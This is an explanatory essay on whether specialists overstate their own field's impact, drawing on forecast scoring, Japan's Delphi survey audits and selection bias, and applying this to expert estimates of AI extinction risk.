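# How well experts forecast their own field's world-changing impact, and how superforecasters compare

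## The question, the argument and how forecasts are scored

Scientists and engineers often forecast how their own field will change the world, for example that fusion will make electricity cheap or that artificial intelligence (AI) will escape human control. Governments and investors must decide how much to trust these forecasts. Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that the psychologist Philip Tetlock took up this problem in the 1980s. Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going and what would happen next, which made it hard to say what "expert" meant.

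In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable to him, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reported that he also said in the interview that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, but that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, objected that a number does not become scientific because a scientist says it. According to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something very serious might really happen, and he compared it to telling a passenger that a car has a 10% chance of rolling over.

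Hinton sometimes hears warnings from other experts too. In November 2026 he passed on one from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, that an AI takeover might come within 18 months, and he called it terrifying, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026). People further from the field have less to go on. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with a survey in which a quarter of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or something close to it at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Someone who cannot check the reasoning can accept a specialist's figure, or discount it as the enthusiasm or dread of a person who has spent a career on one subject.

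### Experts, generalists and superforecasters

A domain expert is a person with recognised training, publications or work in the field that a question is about. Researchers who survey experts need rules for deciding who qualifies. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) selected experts by citations, papers at leading conferences, jobs at AI companies and posts at policy institutes, and they recruited economists as well as computer scientists. Who counts as a domain expert depends on the question. A designer of neural networks is a domain expert on what the next network will do, but may know no more than anyone else about how hospitals buy software.

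A generalist forecaster makes forecasts on many subjects without being a specialist in them. Superforecasters are the generalists with the best scores. Most of them earned the title in a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the tournament. Five teams gave probabilities for hundreds of possible events, mostly geopolitical and generally between a month and a year away. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, with thousands of online volunteers. Each year they ranked the volunteers by accuracy, named the top 2% superforecasters and put them in teams together for the following year. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), one such selection picked sixty people out of about 2,800.

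People can now also become superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project. It runs an open forecasting site with more than 100,000 users and invites some of the best to join its nearly 200 professional superforecasters. The company judges candidates on "accuracy, quality, and other factors", according to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*, so selection depends less purely on scores than it did in the tournament. Either way, the title reflects a record on a particular kind of question. It does not imply a lack of education (57% of the original volunteers had postgraduate training).

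### Four kinds of claim

"This technology will change the world" can mean that a capability will arrive by some date, that people will adopt it widely, that its use will change the economy or society, or that it will cause a catastrophe. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate capability, deployment and societal transformation, and warn that each may follow its own timeline. They cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work.

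A forecaster can therefore be too high on one claim and too low on another. Suppose an engineer forecasts that software will match radiologists at reading scans by 2035, and that half of all hospitals will rely on it by 2040. If it does so in 2030, but only a tenth of hospitals rely on it in 2040, the engineer underestimated how soon the software would be capable and overestimated how widely it would be used. In a similar real case, Hinton predicted in 2016 that radiology would cease to exist within five years. *Fool's Expertise* (Cantrill, 2026) traces his error to a mistaken idea of the job, since radiologists do much more than interpret images.

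Forecasts of timing and forecasts of risk can also change separately, and one can be right when the other is wrong. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reported that Hinton told the BBC his time horizon had shrunk from 30–50 years to 10–20, and then to perhaps ten or fewer. In December 2024 he had put the risk of extinction at 10–20% over thirty years, so his risk estimate has changed much less than his time horizon.

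Some claims are also conditional. Christiano spoke of something like a coin flip if the laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes, conditions that may not be met. La Nouvelle Tribune also reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%.

### How to tell whether a forecast was too high

An overestimate is a probability that proves too high once people have counted outcomes. If a virologist gives a pandemic a 20% chance and a generalist gives it 5%, we can't tell from the disagreement alone who is wrong. The same is true of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which the Forecasting Research Institute compared experts' and superforecasters' probabilities for such disasters in 2022.

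Scoring forecasts requires resolved questions, meaning ones whose answers are now known, and agreement in advance about what would count as a yes. Murphy and colleagues write out these resolution criteria before anyone forecasts, because when a question is vague, people with opposite views can each claim afterwards to have been right.

With enough resolved questions, one can check a forecaster's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. In a city where it rains on one day in five, someone who forecasts a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. That 20% is the base rate, how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Kokotajlo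 reports that Tetlock advises starting from the base rate and then adjusting for the details of the case. An event without precedent has no obvious base rate, which is roughly what Hinton said about extinction.

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

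Now let two forecasters consider the same ten events. One gives each event 30%, the other gives each 10%. If one event happens, the 30% forecaster has one gap of 0.7 and nine of 0.3, and scores (0.49 + 9 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.13. The 10% forecaster has one gap of 0.9 and nine of 0.1, and scores (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09. If four events happen, the ranking flips:

| Events that happen (of ten) | Score of the 30% forecaster | Score of the 10% forecaster |
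|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The forecasts are the same in every row, so whether the 30% forecaster was alarmist or the 10% forecaster complacent depends on what happened. If a forecaster gives every event the probability *p* and a fraction *f* of the events happen, the score is (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*). The second term is the same for everyone, so the forecaster whose *p* is closer to *f* wins, and the 10% and 30% forecasters tie if 20% of the events happen. A person who believes the chance is *f* therefore expects the best score from forecasting *f*. Statisticians call this kind of score a proper scoring rule, and Murphy and colleagues tie their panellists' rewards to such rules to encourage honest answers.

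Luck matters in small samples. If each of the ten events really had a 10% chance, independently of the others, three or more would still happen about 7% of the time, and the worse forecaster would come out ahead. The score barely separates forecasters on a single unlikely event. If humanity survives the decade, a forecaster who said 10% gets 0.01 and one who said 1% gets 0.0001. If it doesn't, no one will be left to score the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts, which are needed to check calibration, among the main weaknesses of forecasting about human-level AI.

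Published Brier scores use one of two scales. Brier's original formula, which IARPA's tournament used, adds the squared error in the probability that the event happens to the squared error in the probability that it doesn't. This doubles every score on a yes-or-no question. A forecaster who is 80% confident each time and right 80% of the time scores 0.32 on the original scale and 0.16 on the scale in the table.

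### The argument for discounting the specialist

The case for marking down a specialist's number has four premises:

1. Specialists overstate the impact of their own field.
2. The causes of that overstatement also act on forecasts of AI risk.
3. Generalists with proven records are more accurate than specialists.
4. Accuracy on short-run questions carries over to long-run risk.

If all four premises hold, a listener should move a specialist's probability toward the one proven generalists give. The conclusion depends on each premise. Someone who accepts only that specialists overstate things, including AI risk, knows which way to correct but not how far. The generalists provide a figure to correct toward, which is useful only if their skill extends to events that are decades away or have never happened.

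Each step of this argument is open to question. Enthusiasm for a technology gives experts an obvious reason to exaggerate its benefits, but a less obvious reason to say that it will kill everyone. Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters* (2015) gives the popular version of the claim about generalists' accuracy, that an amateur with a good forecasting record will generally beat an expert without one, but this leaves out experts who also have good records. Murphy and colleagues suggest short-run accuracy as one potential way for policymakers to choose between long-run forecasts, and they plan to study how the two relate. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) raises a similar doubt about AI systems that now match the best human forecasters on standard questions, because researchers still have to learn how that success declines on other types of questions.

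Two related arguments differ from this one. Cantrill argues that Hinton's claims go far beyond his expertise, so that he speaks about the fate of humanity as a layman with a famous name. That objection would apply even if specialists did not exaggerate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that probabilities "carry no authority by themselves" and that nobody's estimate of extinction risk from AI rests on a validated method. If they are right, a superforecaster's 1% is no better founded than a specialist's 10%, and there is no reliable figure to correct the specialist's estimate toward.

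### The argument for listening to the specialist

The rival argument is that specialists see change first because they know the mechanisms. Whether a technology will get past its next obstacle depends on which experiments have failed, what limits the current design, how quickly costs are falling, and other such details. People in the field learn these things early, often before anyone has published them, while generalists mostly read about them later. Forecasters who rely on base rates are also at a disadvantage when something really new is coming, because the historical record contains no instance of it. So a specialist's higher forecast may reflect early information, which is lost when the forecast is averaged with lower ones, just when it would be most useful.

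In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) gives the example of Svante Arrhenius, who made the first estimate of global warming from human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896. By her reckoning, this was about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus. She attributes such delays to science's conservative norms about what counts as evidence. There are good reasons for these norms, since scientists have biases and conflicts of interest like everyone else. But they make the institution much slower than some individuals, so a correct early warning can look like one person's speculation for decades.

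Cotra picked Arrhenius with hindsight. To decide whether to believe him, a listener in 1896 would have needed to know how many other specialists were predicting great changes that never came.

Even people who favour generalist forecasters give specialists a large role. Kokotajlo reports that Tetlock thinks people devoted to one big idea build the detailed causal models and raise the questions that good forecasters then draw on. If he is right, generalists cannot simply replace specialists. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists domain expertise among the factors that correlated with accuracy in the tournament, though below past performance in the same broad domain.

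The harder problem for this side is that specialists with the same knowledge disagree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Knowing the mechanisms evidently does not determine the forecast. Trusting the specialists therefore means either choosing some of them or combining all their forecasts, for instance by taking the median, which would obscure a lone forecaster like Arrhenius about as much as a panel of generalists would.

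Both sides may be right about different claims. A specialist could be the best available guide to when a capability will arrive but a poor guide to what firms and governments will do with it. Discounting a specialist's forecast also does not always change the decision. In Hinton's example, a passenger who lowers the driver's 10% estimate to 3% would probably still not get into the car.

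## How specialists' forecasts for their own technologies have turned out

The case for discounting specialists' forecasts assumes that they overstate what their own field will do. Well-known misses, such as Hinton's forecast about radiologists, can't show how often specialists are wrong, because people repeat the worst forecasts and forget the rest. A fair test needs a full set of forecasts, recorded in advance and later checked one by one. The Japanese government has produced several such sets by surveying scientists and engineers with the Delphi method.

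### The Delphi method

The RAND Corporation designed the Delphi survey in the 1950s to get better forecasts out of experts than an ordinary meeting would, by pooling what they know without the personal and political conflicts that can spoil a discussion. Rowe (2001) gives it four necessary features: the panellists answer anonymously, they answer more than once, the organisers show them the group's answers between rounds, and the organisers combine the final answers statistically.

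Japan has the longest unbroken record of such forecasts. Its government has run a survey about every five years since 1971, each time looking thirty years ahead. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes the procedure. Respondents rate the importance of several hundred topics, such as the development of an HIV vaccine, and say when they expect each one. In a second round, they see a summary of the first-round answers and can change their own. The panel's forecast for each topic is the median year. Germany also carried out the survey, a year behind Japan (Cuhls, 2016).

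Seeing other people's answers makes a panel slightly less optimistic. *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), by NISTEP, a Japanese government institute, covers 1,072 topics. Between the two rounds, the average forecast moved 0.7 years later, and the span of years containing the middle half of the answers shrank by about a quarter. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that the median forecast changed for about a fifth of topics, generally to a date two or three years later. Answers changed most for topics expected further in the future and for those about putting a technology to use in society.

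### Specialists compared with other respondents

Respondents also rate their own knowledge of each topic, so researchers can compare specialists with everyone else. Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2002) made this comparison for the German Delphi of 1993 and the Austrian one of 1998. The more people said they knew about a topic, the more optimistic they were. Among those who rated themselves highest, experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration, both about whether the innovation would be realised and about who might lead in exploiting it. The bias was larger for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones. Tichy attributes the bias to the experts' own involvement and to their underestimating the problems of realising and spreading a technology. He still considers self-rating a sound way to choose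 experts, but he recommends panels that mix degrees of knowledge and kinds of employer.

In the sixth Japanese survey, respondents with high expertise expected the forecast developments to happen 1.5 years earlier on average than respondents as a whole did. They expected earlier dates in all fourteen fields, with the difference ranging from half a year in information technology to 2.4 years in the life sciences. The average for all respondents includes the specialists, so the gap between them and the other respondents is probably somewhat wider.

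These comparisons show that specialists are more optimistic than their colleagues, but not that they are wrong. Sometimes the optimists are closer. Yokoo reports that the sixth survey's panel expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015, but that the birth of Dolly the sheep became public in February 1997, just after the panel had answered, so the most optimistic respondent on that topic was the most accurate.

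Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, reached the opposite conclusion to Tichy. They analysed Japan's fifth survey, whose respondents included people with little expertise in the topics, and concluded that groups made up only of experts would give more reliable results. But the panel had expected fewer than 2% of the survey's topics to be realised within ten years, so hardly any of its forecasts had come due by 1997. Neither study could show which respondents were right, because that would require waiting until the forecasts came due and counting how many had come true.

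### Japan's reviews of its own forecasts

NISTEP has repeatedly reviewed how old technology forecasts turned out. In its first review, described in *The 5th Technology Forecast*, it found that 64% of 530 topics from the 1971 survey had come true at least in part. The 1997 report contains a fuller review of the first two surveys. Expert subcommittees sorted the old topics in their fields into realised by 1996, partially realised and unrealised. They called a topic partially realised if only some of its parts had come true, or if its wording was too vague to settle whether it had.

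The headline result was that 26% of the topics they assessed from the first survey had fully come true, and 64% had done so at least in part. For the second survey the figures were 21% and 63%. These samples include topics with later dates that had already come true but leave out those that hadn't, which flatters the panels a little. NISTEP also gives results for every topic, grouped by the date the panel had expected:

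| Date expected by the panel | First survey (1971): topics | Fully realised by 1996 | At least partly | Second survey (1976): topics | Fully realised by 1996 | At least partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1980 | 29 | 45% | 86% | – | – | – |
| 1981–1985 | 212 | 37% | 76% | 15 | 40% | 87% |
| 1986–1990 | 244 | 20% | 59% | 217 | 28% | 71% |
| 1991–1995 | 75 | 9% | 35% | 239 | 16% | 54% |
| 1996–2000 | 47 | 9% | 26% | 130 | 7% | 30% |
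| 2001 or later | 37 | 3% | 22% | 55 | 2% | 18% |

If a panel's dates were as likely to be too late as too early, about half of its topics would come true by their dates, and more would come true later. On the strict count, the Japanese panels fell far short of this. Of the 241 topics that the first panel expected by 1985, about 38% had fully come true by 1996. Of the topics expected by 1995, 26% of those in the first survey and 22% of those in the second had fully come true.

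If partial successes are included, both figures rise to nearly two thirds, and the panels look only moderately optimistic. The result therefore depends heavily on what the reviewers accepted as partial success, and they could be very generous. Yokoo's examples of forecasts from the fifth survey, in 1992, that reviewers counted as partially realised in 2009 include space tourism around the Earth, anti-ageing therapy based on an understanding of how ageing works, and balancing the Earth's heat budget through human effort.

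The reviewers were also lenient about timing. Yokoo says they did not compare expected and actual years, because it is often hard to say exactly when a technology arrived. A topic the panel expected in 1980 that came true in 1995 therefore counts as a full success.

The same leniency weakens the evidence that panels are sometimes too cautious. Yokoo reports that 20–30% of the topics expected after the date of a review had already come true by then, and the last two rows of the table show something similar. But very few of these topics were fully realised. She also lists thirteen topics from the fifth survey that arrived more than five years early, nine of them in medicine and the life sciences, but the reviewers had judged all thirteen only partially realised. Dolly is a much clearer example of excessive caution.

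The panels set their dates too early, but they were better at telling likely topics from unlikely ones. In both surveys, topics with early dates came true more often than topics with late dates. Of the topics that at least 30% of respondents had said would never happen, 81% from the first survey and 90% from the second were still unrealised in 1996.

Success also varied by field. In the second survey, 42% of the information topics that NISTEP assessed had fully come true, compared with 5% of the transport topics. Including partial successes raises the transport figure to 40%. Yokoo reports low rates for transport and energy across the first five surveys.

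Forecast dates for some hard problems kept moving later. In the second survey, the panel expected techniques to stop cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. The fifth survey's panels said 2007 or 2011, and the ninth survey's said 2023, with general clinical use by 2032. The forecast date for urban traffic control moved from 1983 in the first survey to 2003 in the fifth, and it was still listed as unrealised in 2009.

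Did later panels do any better? 未来工学研究所's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering, compares the first five surveys, each about twenty years on. The share of topics that had fully come true was 28% for the first survey, then 21%, 20%, 16% and finally 10% for the fifth. This looks like steady decline, but the questions had changed. About 24% of the first survey's topics had dates within ten years, against 1.7% of the fifth's. Later surveys also had more topics about the widespread use of a technology, which are harder to judge and often end up as partial successes. In the fifth survey 58% of topics were partial successes, against 36% in the first, so the combined figure rose slightly, from 64% to 68%. (For the second survey the institute gives 63% as the partial share alone. NISTEP gives 63% for full and partial successes together,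 so the later figure is probably a slip.)

A more recent review, 未来工学研究所's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), covered 1,596 topics from the surveys of the 1990s. Its reviewers first looked for press releases and news reports, then sent a questionnaire about the unsettled topics to a network of experts, and then consulted experts who had experience with these surveys. About 70% of the topics had come true at least in part. The panels did no worse than before, even though the sample included 147 topics from the fifth survey that an earlier review had found unrealised.

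These results apply to whole panels, and not all the respondents were specialists in the topics they answered. The most expert respondents gave somewhat earlier dates, so they probably missed by more on developments that arrived late. But the less expert respondents were also too early, and using only their dates would have removed just a year or two from errors of ten or twenty years.

### Other forecasts of technology

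Few of the Japanese topics concern the size of a technology's effect. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* comes closer to measuring that. It follows forty technologies for ten to fifteen years after the magazine *MIT Technology Review* named them as breakthroughs, and counts a technology as a success if its sales passed $10 billion. Four of the forty did. An earlier review had judged more than 40% of Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 technology forecasts successful. The two reviews used different criteria and covered different periods, and $10 billion in sales within fifteen years is a demanding test. The magazine's picks were also not a survey of specialists, so they are better evidence of published enthusiasm for new technology than of the judgement of people in the field.

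People also choose whether to publish predictions, so a collection of them can be badly optimistic even if the average specialist is not. Companies that need money and attention have good reason to announce early dates, while people who think a technology impossible or irrelevant seldom publish a date. For example, cultured meat, which producers grow from animal cells, has progressed more slowly than the predictions as a whole implied.

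### Human-level AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected predictions, going back to the 1950s, of when human-level AI would arrive, and compared experts with non-experts. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post written on Sotala's behalf, reports little difference in accuracy between the two groups. That is evidence against trusting the experts more, and equally against thinking them especially prone to exaggerate. Because human-level AI had not yet arrived, the comparison could only show that some predictions were too early, not that any were too late.

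Sotala suspected that experts who volunteer a prediction differ from experts who answer a survey. The post offers one piece of evidence, a poll that Donald Michie conducted in 1973 among people working in or around AI. He asked when machines would reach the level of an adult human:

| Answer in 1973 | Implied date | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1978 | 0 |
| 10 years | 1983 | 1 |
| 20 years | 1993 | 16 |
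| 50 years | 2023 | 20 |
| More than 50 years | After 2023 | 26 |

Of the 63 experts, 17 (27%) predicted that machines would reach adult human level by 1993 at the latest, which was clearly too early. Another 20 said it would take fifty years. If no machine had reached that level by 2023, they were also too early, which brings the total to 37 (59%). But the largest group said it would take more than fifty years. The median answer was fifty years, which will be a fairly small error if human-level AI arrives in the 2030s.

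This is a single poll with coarse answers, and the post presents it as only one data point. Still, it doesn't fit the popular story that early AI researchers all expected success within a generation. The views of the field's boldest members in 1973 did not represent what most researchers believed.

### Falling costs

So far, specialists have mostly predicted developments too early, but cost forecasts have sometimes been too pessimistic. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for rapidly advancing technologies, especially solar panels and batteries, have overestimated costs. The paper is only indirect evidence that specialists are too cautious, because it discusses cost projections in general rather than specialists' personal estimates.

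Specialists do seem to be worse at this than a simple formula. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, experts have performed poorly when researchers asked them directly for future costs, particularly for technologies at an early stage, and Meng and colleagues (2021) found that models based on experience curves forecast the costs of energy technologies better. An experience curve assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage, the experience rate, each time the total amount ever produced doubles. If *C*₀ is the cost when total production is *Q*₀, the cost at production *Q* is

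*C* = *C*₀ × (*Q*/*Q*₀)^(−*b*)

and the experience rate is 1 − 2^(−*b*). With a rate of 20%, five doublings reduce the cost to 0.8⁵, or about 33% of its starting level. Ten doublings reduce it to about 11%.

The formula needs production data, which a new technology doesn't have. The geothermal paper describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024) that avoids this problem. They ask experts how complex a technology's design is and how much it must be customised for each site, then derive an experience rate from the answers and the record of older technologies of the same type. When they tested the method on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83–100%. The experts' knowledge of how the machines work was useful even though their direct cost estimates were poor, which supports the view that other people, or a formula, may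 be better at turning specialists' knowledge into a forecast.

### Too early on deployment, too cautious on costs?

These results suggest that specialists expect people to adopt a technology sooner than they do, and expect its cost to fall more slowly than it does. The evidence on adoption is fairly good. Tichy finds that specialists underestimate the problems of diffusion, and the Japanese panels gave dates that were too early for many technologies they expected to be in use by now.

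But the Japanese specialists were also too optimistic about when the technology itself would work. NISTEP's subcommittees found that technical problems were by far the most common reason topics had not been realised, ahead of cost, social obstacles and lack of demand. In medicine, Yokoo attributes more than three quarters of the unrealised topics to technical problems. For example, the fifth survey's panel expected an HIV vaccine in 2003, but there was no vaccine to adopt. The difficulty of changing habits in hospitals, firms and governments explains some of the optimism, but specialists' dates for the science itself also need correcting.

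The second half of the pattern, that specialists are too cautious about costs, has weaker support. It rests mainly on solar and battery projections in general rather than specialists' own estimates, and specialists have also been too optimistic about cost. In 1977 a Japanese panel expected highly efficient solar cell materials to be available by 1995 at a thousandth of the 1977 price or less, which did not happen. The same survey, which followed the oil crisis, included many alternatives to oil, but oil prices later stabilized and technologies such as coal liquefaction were too expensive to compete. Cost was also a major obstacle in transport, construction and space. Adjusting those forecasts on the assumption that specialists are too cautious about costs would have made them worse.

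The two halves are also in some tension, because on an experience curve cost depends on how much people build. A forecaster who correctly expects cost to fall 20% with each doubling of production, but expects five doublings when ten occur, will forecast about three times the actual cost. So at least part of an error about cost may be an error about deployment, and a technology that becomes cheap faster than its specialists expect will probably also spread faster than they expect. The kind of technology may be what matters. Solar panels and batteries are small, standard products that factories make in huge numbers, while a traffic control system or a coal liquefaction plant is a large project that engineers must fit to its site.

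Readers could reasonably add some years to a specialist's date for a new drug or transport system. But the audits don't provide a single correction for every technology, and for a cheap product whose output doubles every few years, the specialist's date may be too late even without added years.

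## Why specialists might overstate their field, and why they might understate it

The Japanese panels mostly forecast their own technologies too early. Whether that is a reason to lower an AI researcher's estimate of extinction risk depends on why. If researchers forecast a vaccine too early because they hope for it, the same hope would make them underestimate the chance of a disaster. But if they do so because they forget how slowly hospitals change, they may also expect a dangerous technology to spread sooner than it will.

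### Selection into the field

People who expect a field to succeed are more likely to join it. This creates a selection effect, a difference between groups caused by who joins them rather than by what members learn there. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies this idea to forecasts of human-level AI. People who already expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI research, and AI researchers who think human-level AI could come soon are more likely to work on it directly, in the subfield of artificial general intelligence (AGI). "Optimistic" here means expecting the technology soon, whether or not one welcomes it.

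Specialists can overstate their field even if they are rational. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, models people who start with different beliefs and choose whatever they think is most likely to succeed. They are more likely to choose an option they have overestimated than one they have underestimated. In the model, they also credit successes to their own choice and blame failures on outside causes, so a few failures may not correct their overestimate.

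The evidence for AI comes from public statements about when human-level AI would arrive. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts those made since 2000 by the speaker's field. The median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else, though the last two groups made only six statements each. From these gaps, AI Impacts estimates that selection makes AGI researchers' dates at most about two decades earlier than other AI researchers', and AI researchers' dates at most several decades earlier than other people's.

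These are upper limits because the groups may differ for reasons other than selection. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) considers two such reasons. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own projects will take, or their closeness to the work may show them something that others will learn later. The spread of dates within each group could not separate these explanations from selection, since all three roughly fit the data. AI Impacts also mentions a survey in which computer scientists and other academics held fairly similar views, which counts against a large effect.

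Selection also affects which specialists' forecasts are recorded after they join a field. Sotala suspected that people who volunteer predictions differ from those who answer surveys, and Grace notes that the volunteers give earlier dates. Researchers also choose whether to answer a survey. A commenter on the forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* points out that only about 17% responded to one survey of AI researchers. The same commenter objects to treating researchers who work on long-term AI at OpenAI and DeepMind as representative of the field. That would be like polling philosophers of religion, most of whom are theists, to show that most philosophers believe in God.

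### How large the effect can be

Selection alone can raise the average estimate of a risk within a field, even if the people who enter have learned nothing about that risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that people's estimates range evenly from 0 to 20%, with an average of 10%. If a person's chance of entering the field is proportional to their estimate, someone who says 20% is twice as likely to enter as someone who says 10%, and the entrants average 13.3%. If only people above 10% enter, they average 15%.

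The size of the effect depends on how much people disagreed beforehand. When entry is proportional to a person's estimate, the entrants' average is

*μ* + *σ*²/*μ*

where *μ* is the average estimate in the whole population and *σ*² is the variance, a measure of how widely the estimates differ. In the example, *σ*² is 20²/12, or 33.3, so selection adds 33.3/10 = 3.3 percentage points. The average before entry is 10% in every row of this table:

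| Estimates before anyone enters | Entrants' average if entry is proportional to the estimate | Entrants' average if only those above 10% enter |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 8% to 12% | 10.1% | 11% |
| Evenly from 0 to 20% | 13.3% | 15% |
| Nine in ten people say 1%, one in ten says 91% | 82.9% | 91% |

Selection has little effect when most people roughly agree about a risk, but it can be the dominant influence when a small minority is nearly certain of disaster. Opinions about extinction from AI differ widely even among AI researchers, so selection could have a large effect there.

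The entrants aren't necessarily wrong. Their average is 3.3 points too high only if the original 10% was correct. If the true risk were 15%, selection would have produced a group whose average was closer to the truth than the public's.

### Builders and risk specialists

People who fear a technology are presumably less likely to build it. Suppose, in the same invented population, that the chance of becoming a builder is highest for people who put the risk at 0% and falls steadily to zero for those who put it at 20%. The builders' average estimate is then 6.7%. People who enter the field to study the risk have an average estimate of 13.3%, twice as high, although both groups have the same information.

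"AI experts" can mean either group. Both probably include many people who expected powerful AI early, but selection would push their estimates of danger in opposite directions. Hinton made his name building neural networks, so selection into the field is no reason to expect him to give a high estimate of extinction risk. It is more of a reason to discount a high estimate from someone who chose to work on AI because they already thought it might kill everyone.

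Surveys in other fields fit the idea that people who develop a technology see less danger in it. In nanotechnology, the scientists who develop new materials generally see less risk than those who assess or regulate their effects. *Evaluating chemical risks*, a survey of the British Toxicology Society, found that toxicologists in industry had more favourable attitudes towards chemicals than those in universities. The toxicologists also disagreed considerably when judging the same summaries of animal studies, so their attitudes could have affected their conclusions. But the survey can't show whether working in industry made people more favourable or whether people who were already favourable went to work there.

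Specialists sometimes worry more about their field than outsiders do. ASU News' *Nanotech's impacts worry scientists* describes a survey of 363 leading American nanotechnology scientists and engineers and a telephone survey of the public. More than 30% of the scientists were concerned about risks to human health, compared with 20% of the public, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey* (2007). For new kinds of pollution, the figures were 20% and 15%. David Guston, one of the researchers, said it was unusual for experts to see more risk in a new technology than the public does. If he is right about the usual pattern, it would be a mistake to discount specialists' views of most technologies on the grounds that they exaggerate danger. The surveys didn't test whose concern was justified.

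### Wanted and unwanted outcomes

Desirability bias is the tendency to think an outcome more likely because one wants it, or less likely because one doesn't. It would lead people who build a technology to give higher odds of success and lower odds of disaster.

Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, found that participants in six Delphi studies gave higher probabilities to developments they wanted than to ones they felt neutral about, and lower probabilities to ones they didn't want. The bias shrank over successive rounds but did not always disappear.

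Such a correlation does not prove that the wish caused the forecast. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, cite the 1932 US presidential election, when 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's expected their own candidate to win. What voters know about a candidate can affect both their support and their expectations, and some people back whoever they think will win. Similarly, an engineer may want a technology to succeed because it already looks workable.

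Experiments can avoid this problem by giving people a reason to want one outcome. *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009) found only thirty such studies. The clearest effect came from card games in which players predicted whether the next card would be marked. They said yes more often when a marked card would win them money than when it would lose them money. But when people gave probabilities for chance events instead of yes-or-no predictions, their wishes made essentially no difference. Krizan and Windschitl suspect that people guess hopefully when they have no other basis for a guess.

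Only seven of the thirty studies asked for probabilities of events such as competitions or stock market movements, which are closer to what specialists forecast. These studies found a bias overall, but its size varied a lot. Such experiments also usually involve small stakes, so they may miss the effect of hoping that one's life's work will succeed.

Experience may not remove the bias where it exists. Massey and colleagues (2011) suggest that experience helps people tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but also gives them more material for justifying the predictions they prefer.

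Other experiments found that a personal stake can make bad outcomes seem more likely too. Krizan and Windschitl describe work by Vosgerau in which people gave higher probabilities to outcomes that were good or bad for them than to neutral ones. They also describe a World Cup football experiment by Bar-Hillel and colleagues, in which people who would receive money if a particular team won rated its chances higher. Drawing attention to the team in the questionnaire had a similar effect. If attention works this way on specialists, a person who has spent years thinking about one kind of disaster may overestimate its probability, however much they want to avoid it.

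In an experiment reported in *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009), people judged a controllable event more likely when it would be extremely bad than when it would be fairly neutral, even though they could see the actual odds. Harris and colleagues suggest that this is because underestimating the chance of such a bad event does more harm than overestimating it.

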